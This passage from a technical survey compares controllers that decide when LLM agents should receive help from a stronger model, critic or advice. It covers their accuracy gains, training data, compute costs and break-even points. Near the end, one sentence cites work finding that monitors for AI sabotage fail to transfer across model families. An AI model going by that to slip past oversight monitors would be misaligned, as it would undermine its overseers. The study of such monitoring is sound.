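ReDAct matched GPT-5.2 with about 15% of the calls and little more than a third of the cost. But random handovers produced 8.7 points of the 12.5-point gain, so most of the benefit came from occasional help from a better model. Choosing uncertain steps accounts for the remaining 3.8 points, which is only slightly more than one standard error. On MiniGrid, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal square, ReDAct didn't quite match the larger model. It raised Qwen3-80B's success rate from 85.5% to 95.0%, compared with 93.0% for random handovers and 99.0% for GPT-5.2 alone.

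On ALFWorld, the uncertain steps tended to come late. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes less sure as it gets deeper into a failing attempt. The signal may therefore often trigger after the best time for help. Late handovers also take more compute, because the larger model has to read a longer history.

*Improving LLM Reasoning under Uncertainty with Coach-Player Multi-agent* describes a system in which a Coach gives an uncertain Player advice instead of a replacement action. The Coach adds this advice, such as a clarification of the goal, to the Player's context. The trigger combines normalised entropy, which is usually the entropy divided by its maximum, with the top-two margin, which is the gap in probability between the two likeliest options. For the choice between sink, counter and cabinet, the normalised entropy is 1.08/log 3 ≈ 0.98 and the margin is 0.40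 − 0.35 = 0.05, and both indicate high uncertainty. The abstract reports higher success rates and shorter attempts on ALFWorld than single-agent baselines, but gives no figures.

Many companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal token probabilities, so an operator whose main agent is a closed model may not have them. This is one reason Zhang and colleagues ask the agent for its confidence instead. ReDAct needs token probabilities only from its small model, so the larger one can be closed.

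### Asking a prompted model to judge

A prompted language model can also read the agent's trajectory and judge whether it needs correcting, much as SWE-PRM scores software agents. It can look for problems that uncertainty measures miss, such as a confident agent repeating the same search, but it has to read the growing trajectory at every check.

*Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Scoville, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that prompts can do much of the controller's work. Its method, CDS, is for written reasoning, not for agents acting in an environment. A model first rates the problem from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or picking out relevant information, and keeps the four highest. In each round, a prompted evaluator assesses the work so far and lists missing information and results that need checking. Another prompt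 produces an estimate of how much of each demand remains. A prompted controller uses all this to write the next instruction, unless the evaluator has judged the problem solved.

The controller relies on a written assessment and gives guidance in every round until it judges the problem solved, which is its only clear threshold. CDS improved accuracy by an average of 21.9% over direct answers and 9% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, across three models and six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. The repeated rounds use much more computation than a direct answer, so the controller's choices may explain only part of that improvement.

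A judge's usefulness also depends on whether it can spot an agent's mistakes. The prompted model that Duan and colleagues tested missed many unresolved errors until they added classifiers trained on past errors. A prompted judge can still be a reasonable starting point when there are no past errors to train on.

### How much tuning "training-free" allows

None of these methods updates a model's weights, but someone still has to choose their settings, often with the help of practice tasks.

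| Method | When it intervenes | What its designers chose or tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ReflAct | Before every action | An instruction and one worked example |
| RefRea | At fixed intervals | The interval and the similarity threshold |
| AUQ | When stated confidence is below τ | τ, using results on validation tasks |
| ReDAct | When the action's uncertainty is above a threshold | The threshold, using 100 unaided attempts |
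| CDS | Every round until the problem seems solved | The number of demands to track, using a search over settings |

Methods without training are therefore not sharply different from trained controllers. ReDAct used 100 practice attempts to set a single threshold, while the trained DIAL controller used 50 to fit a small regression. DIAL's attempts took more work because it also had to measure the benefit of a search at many steps. Both need new practice data if the agent changes enough to shift its uncertainty scores.

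Zhang and colleagues say they kept the confidence threshold τ fixed because varying it from step to step would typically require a trained controller. They give STeCa as an example, although it has no separate controller. AUQ reconsiders an action only when confidence is below τ, so making the agent more cautious before risky actions requires raising τ, not lowering it as they suggest. An operator could set a higher threshold by hand for actions such as clicking "Buy Now", without training anything.

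Several of these methods also depend on training that others have already done. ReDAct needs a larger model that is better at the task, and a prompted judge needs a model that can recognise the agent's mistakes. If the agent is already the strongest model available, ReDAct has no better model to hand over to. AUQ and ReflAct can still work, because they rely on the agent to reconsider its own actions. VoS did better than the AUQ and ReDAct triggers, but it had learned from thousands of measured interventions.

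## What training costs and when it pays

Training VoS took about 82,000 replayed attempts, while an untrained trigger needs no such data. Whether the data is worth collecting depends on how many agent steps that takes, how much the controller improves results on each later task, and how many tasks it handles before the agent is replaced.

### Counting the agent's steps

Rollouts are expensive because each one runs to the end of the task. Scoring the action at step t of an m-step trajectory with N rollouts takes about N(m − t) further steps, so scoring every action takes

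N × m(m − 1)/2

For a 20-step trajectory and five rollouts, that is 5 × 190 = 950 further agent steps. A trajectory twice as long would take 3,900. Failing rollouts often run to the step limit, so the actual counts can be higher.

STeCa avoids some of this by stopping at the first flagged action. The total falls from 950 to 425 if that action is step 5 of 20, but only to 725 if it is step 10, because the early steps have the longest rollouts.

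Wang and colleagues had 2,851 expert trajectories for ALFWorld, averaging 8 steps. Scoring each one in full would take about 140 steps, or about 400,000 for the whole set. For VirtualHome's 4,920 trajectories, the total would be about 1.5 million at the published average of 11.5 steps. However, the paper also describes keeping only VirtualHome plans of 3 to 10 steps, which can't average 11.5. At 10 steps each, the total would be 1.1 million. Early stopping lowers these totals, but scoring both the expert's action and the agent's own raises them. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on eight A6000 graphics processors and list the computation as a limitation.

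Min and colleagues ran each training task at seven rates of random help, with three repetitions, which makes 21 attempts per task and 21,000 for 1,000 tasks. Many of the steps in those attempts used the helper's stronger model. On the test tasks, random help used 1.1 calls per attempt at a 10% rate and 2.9 at a 30% rate, while constant help used 7.8. Estimating the other rates from these figures gives about 87 calls per training task, or 87,000 in total. The trained helper then makes about one call per task.

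The VoS table has about 44 continuations for each of its 1,864 trajectories, or 11 for each of the four kinds of help. If every trajectory had 12 steps, one kind of help would take 66 further agent steps per trajectory and all four would take 264, for a total of roughly 490,000. The lengths varied, which raises the total because the number of further steps grows with the square of the length.

Replaying only selected states takes far less computation. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the controller that can hand over or quit, found that running both the agent and the expert from the same state took 2.08 times as much computation as running the agent alone on ALFWorld, and 2.04 times as much on ScienceWorld. Quitting needs no run because its value is known.

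Caddie runs 16 continuations from each sampled state, one per critique. Polezhaev and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps on MuSiQue and 800 on ALFWorld, using eight H100 GPUs. If their batch size of 128 means 128 critiques, training took about 256,000 continuations for each MuSiQue critic and 102,000 for the ALFWorld critic. If it means 128 groups of 16 critiques, both numbers are 16 times higher. These estimates exclude the continuations in groups that the procedure discards because every critique had the same result.

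### What each method requires

The table compares four trained methods with ReDAct, the untrained method that hands uncertain actions to a larger model. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the papers' numbers, and the rest come directly from the papers.

| Requirement | STeCa | Min and colleagues' helper | VoS | Caddie | ReDAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 2,851 for ALFWorld, 4,920 for VirtualHome | Only to train the model that gives help | None | None | None |
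| Agent runs | 5 rollouts per scored action | ≈21 attempts per task | ≈44 continuations per trajectory | 16 continuations per sampled state | 100 unaided attempts |
| Text or labels from a stronger model | Thoughts and reflections by GPT-4o | None | None, unless the help comes from one | None | None for the threshold |
| Environment that can return to any step | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Token probabilities | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
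| New data for a new agent | Yes, and the agent itself must train | Yes | Yes | Not always | A new threshold |
| New data for a new kind of task | Yes, including expert trajectories | Yes | Yes | Not always | A new threshold |

All four trained methods also need an automatic score for the finished task. Simulators provide one, but many workplaces would have to build one or pay people to judge the results. ReDAct's threshold needs only the uncertainty scores from ordinary attempts.

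### Running costs

A trained controller also adds computation each time it runs. STeCa's agent needs no second model at test time, so it adds only the text of its reflections and any steps it takes to revise.

The controller from Min and colleagues reads the state before every action. With the middle penalty for requesting help, an attempt took 9.1 agent steps, 9.1 scoring passes by a model as large as the agent, and one helped action. Letting the better model act throughout took 7.8 steps and no scoring passes. Since the better model was the same size as the agent, the controller increased the total computation in that experiment. It could save computation only if the source of help used much more computation per step than the agent.

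Other controllers are almost free to run. The one from Zhang and colleagues reaches a decision in 1.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. VoS's regression is similarly light, but its uncertainty signals may not be. Li and colleagues measured the extra tokens per step for Gemma on AppWorld, where the agent's own step used 7,529 tokens:

| Signal | Extra tokens, rereading the history | Extra tokens, history kept in memory |
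|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and entropy | 0 | 0 |
| Dependence on context | 150 | 150 |
| P(True) | 7,559 | 33 |
| Asking separately for a stated confidence | 7,604 | 75 |

P(True) therefore roughly doubles the tokens processed at each step if the operator's software reprocesses the history, and adds less than 1% if it doesn't. The same is true of an untrained trigger that gets the agent's confidence through a separate request.

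Using a critic like Caddie means generating extra text. On ALFWorld, each critique can have up to 512 tokens, while the agent's own decisions are limited to 128. In the tests on unfamiliar tasks, agents that called the critic usually did so once, which adds little to a long task but a noticeable amount to a short one.

Rolling back a finished attempt means repeating part of the task, which uses far more tokens than writing the advice. For Gemma on AppWorld, the call that writes memory-based guidance uses 3,589 tokens, equal to 0.48 agent steps. This is 5.1% of the tokens used by an intervention, which implies a total of about nine agent steps. For Qwen, the total is between 11 and 12 steps. In online mode, the new steps replace ones the agent would have taken anyway, so only the difference is extra.

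Li and colleagues also compared how much each trigger gained for the steps it used at run time, again with Gemma on AppWorld. VoS beat the best score that any of the five earlier triggers reached at any budget, and it used less than a third as many steps. The result was similar when they counted tokens instead. The comparison leaves out training data, and several of the other triggers need much less of it than VoS does.

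### The break-even point

Suppose training costs F. Let c₀ and c₁ be the running costs per task without and with the controller, p₀ and p₁ the success rates, and v the value of a completed task. The gain per task is

s = (c₀ − c₁) + v(p₁ − p₀)

and training pays for itself after

n = F/s

tasks. If s is zero or negative, it never does.

The online ALFWorld test by Zhang and colleagues can serve as an example. Compared with the controller that used a failure score, the one trained on measured outcomes reduced handovers by 13 percentage points and raised the success rate by 7.7. Assume that a handover costs $0.50 and a completed task is worth $1, and ignore the agent's own steps and any damage from failures. The gain per task from using the better controller is then

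s = 0.13 × $0.50 + 0.077 × $1 = $0.142

Assume also that the training data covers 1,000 states. Training a failure score already requires running the agent from each state, so the extra expense is one handover per state, for a total of F = $500. The better controller breaks even after 500/0.142 ≈ 3,500 tasks.

That leaves out people's time. If building and checking the system takes $5,000 of an engineer's time, the break-even point rises to about 38,700 tasks. At 100 tasks a day, reaching it takes more than a year instead of five weeks.

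The data from Min and colleagues allow a similar estimate, measured in calls to the stronger model. The helper saves 6.8 calls per task compared with constant help, but its success rate is slightly lower. It would need about 12,800 tasks to save as many calls as its training used (87,000). This estimate is too favourable to the helper because it ignores the scoring passes.

The break-even point depends heavily on what the controller replaces. With Gemma on AppWorld, VoS's offline gain was 4.4 points over the agent alone, but only 1.2 points over AUQ's confidence trigger with the same guidance. If only success matters and running costs are equal, an operator who already has that trigger would need almost four times as many tasks to break even as one who runs the agent alone.

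Some of a controller's apparent benefit may come from what it tells the agent rather than when it intervenes. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) describes Outcome Monitors, a system that warns an agent about faults and tells it how to recover. When its developers moved the same number of warnings to other positions, the original timing was better by only 0.88 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.39 to 6.14). Timing could still add a few points, but the measurable gain came from the recovery information, which an operator could have supplied without training a detector.

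Zhang and Chang also show that published results rarely supply a usable value for s. They examined 94 comparisons and diagnostic results from 42 studies of agent components. Only 33 compared results on tasks that the agent carried out, and only 14 of those gave a measure of uncertainty for the difference. They chose the records by hand, so these proportions don't describe the whole field.

An operator with access to the agent's weights can train the agent instead of a critic. In Polezhaev and colleagues' MuSiQue experiments with supplied passages, training the agent for 1,120 steps raised its success rate slightly more than training a critic for 2,000 steps. Training the agent probably took less computation, and it adds no second model at test time. A critic makes more sense when the agent's weights are unavailable or when further training no longer improves the agent.

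### Collecting less data

Much of the VoS table was for research. Choosing among four kinds of help did not beat memory-based guidance alone, so an operator who settles on one kind needs only a quarter of the continuations. On AppWorld, each monitor learned from 129 tasks, so one kind of help at 11 continuations per task would take about 1,400 continuations, which is within reach of a small team. An operator would still need a trial to find out which kind works best.

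Zhang and colleagues cut the data further in a separate ALFWorld test with four options by running the extra branches only where their predictions were most uncertain. They kept 92% of the improvement with a quarter of the branches. In the dollar example, a quarter of the branches would cost $125 instead of $500. If the gain per task also fell by 8%, the break-even point without staff time would fall to about 960 tasks. With $5,000 of staff time included, it would rise slightly, from 38,700 tasks to 39,200, because the savings on data would be too small a part of the total cost to make up for the weaker controller.

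Repeating each branch may also be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues ran every branch once, then repeated two of the options five times at 72 test states each in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The best option changed at only 4.2% of the ALFWorld states and 8.3% of the ScienceWorld states, mostly where the options were nearly equal. A single run is much less reliable when the agent's choices are more random, as they are in STeCa's rollouts.

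Labels from a language model can replace most rollouts, and STeCa did almost as well with GPT-4o's scores. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score both the agent's actions and an expert's alternatives in failed attempts. A step becomes a candidate for training when the agent's action scores low and an alternative scores high. Selecting steps this way could also reduce the number of rollouts. If it picked two steps near the middle of a 20-step trajectory, five rollouts of each action at both steps would take about 200 agent steps instead of 950.

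The easiest label to collect is whether the unaided attempt failed. In online runs with Gemma on AppWorld, a version of VoS trained on that label kept about three quarters of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to need no replays. But Li and colleagues also used the effects measured in replays to choose the harm budget, so an operator without replays would have to guess the budget or test it on live tasks.

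The recordings that Min and colleagues made can serve several budgets, but the helper needs fine-tuning again whenever the penalty for using help changes. Adding a second kind of help requires recording new attempts, some with that kind alone and some with both. This brought no benefit in their experiment, where the helper reached at most 48% with both a better model and search available, compared with 63% for the better model alone.

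### Environments that cannot be reset

VoS, Caddie and STeCa need to return to a chosen step. This can be done without a saved state by restarting the environment and repeating the recorded actions, as long as they have the same results. Zhang and colleagues kept a replay only if it matched the original run at every step. Repeating the actions requires no new output from the agent, so it takes little compute in a simulator.

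Live systems often fail this test. A shop's stock changes, a customer gives a different answer the second time, and a payment can't be repeated for an experiment. One remedy is a simulator, but the controller then learns how help affects simulated customers, who may be more patient or predictable than real ones.

Another remedy is to randomise help across real attempts. Min and colleagues' data collection works this way, since every attempt starts at the beginning and runs forward once. It needs many more attempts, because the attempts with help and those without start from different situations. Suppose about 60% of attempts succeed and help adds 5 percentage points. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the number of attempts n in each group must satisfy

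2 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/n) = 0.05

which gives n ≈ 770. This reveals only the average effect of help. If the controller needs the effect in a situation that arises in one attempt out of ten, each group needs about 7,700 attempts. Randomising also means withholding help from some real tasks and giving it where it may do harm, which an operator may be unwilling to do when actions are irreversible.

Ordinary logs are easier to obtain, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, they contain only the result of the action taken, so using them to estimate the effect of help requires further assumptions. Logs can still train a scorer that ranks proposed actions, as Biré and colleagues did for live websites. Feedback from a stronger model, which Gandhi and colleagues used to train their critics, also avoids resets, but it is based on that model's predictions of what will help, not on measured effects.

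### When the agent is replaced

A controller saves money only if it stays useful past its break-even point. At 100 tasks a day, the $500 controller in the example pays for itself before a new model is likely to replace the agent. At 10 tasks a day, it takes almost a year, and the operator may have changed models by then.

There is little direct evidence on how long controllers stay useful, because these experiments test a few changes of agent and don't follow one controller through successive releases. The clearest measurement comes from Caddie, whose critic for MuSiQue with supplied passages lost most of its benefit once the agent had trained on the task. Training a new critic restored much of that benefit but took another 2,000 steps.

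Yet the original critic also helped three other models it had never been used with, so a change of model doesn't always make a critic obsolete. A likely explanation is that the other models still made the kinds of mistakes the critic had learned to correct, while the agent trained on the task no longer did. If so, a critic is most likely to lose its value when the operator switches to a newer model that is better at their particular task, which is also the switch they are most likely to make.

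Monitors that depend on a model's internal probabilities may become outdated sooner. Li and colleagues trained a separate VoS monitor for each agent and say the method needs new measurements for each benchmark, agent and kind of help. According to the title of Pinto (2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, monitors that look for sabotage "don't transfer across lineages" (families of related models).

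Full retraining may not always be necessary. The threshold usually goes wrong first, because a new agent can shift all the scores without much changing their order. For a fixed harm budget, VoS's threshold depends only on the scores of successful unaided attempts, so an operator could keep the old regression, run the new agent on a set of tasks and recalculate the threshold. Li and colleagues did not test this, and it would fail if the new agent's signals related differently to the value of help. A small set of replays with the new agent would show whether the old predictions still hold, at a fraction of the original cost.
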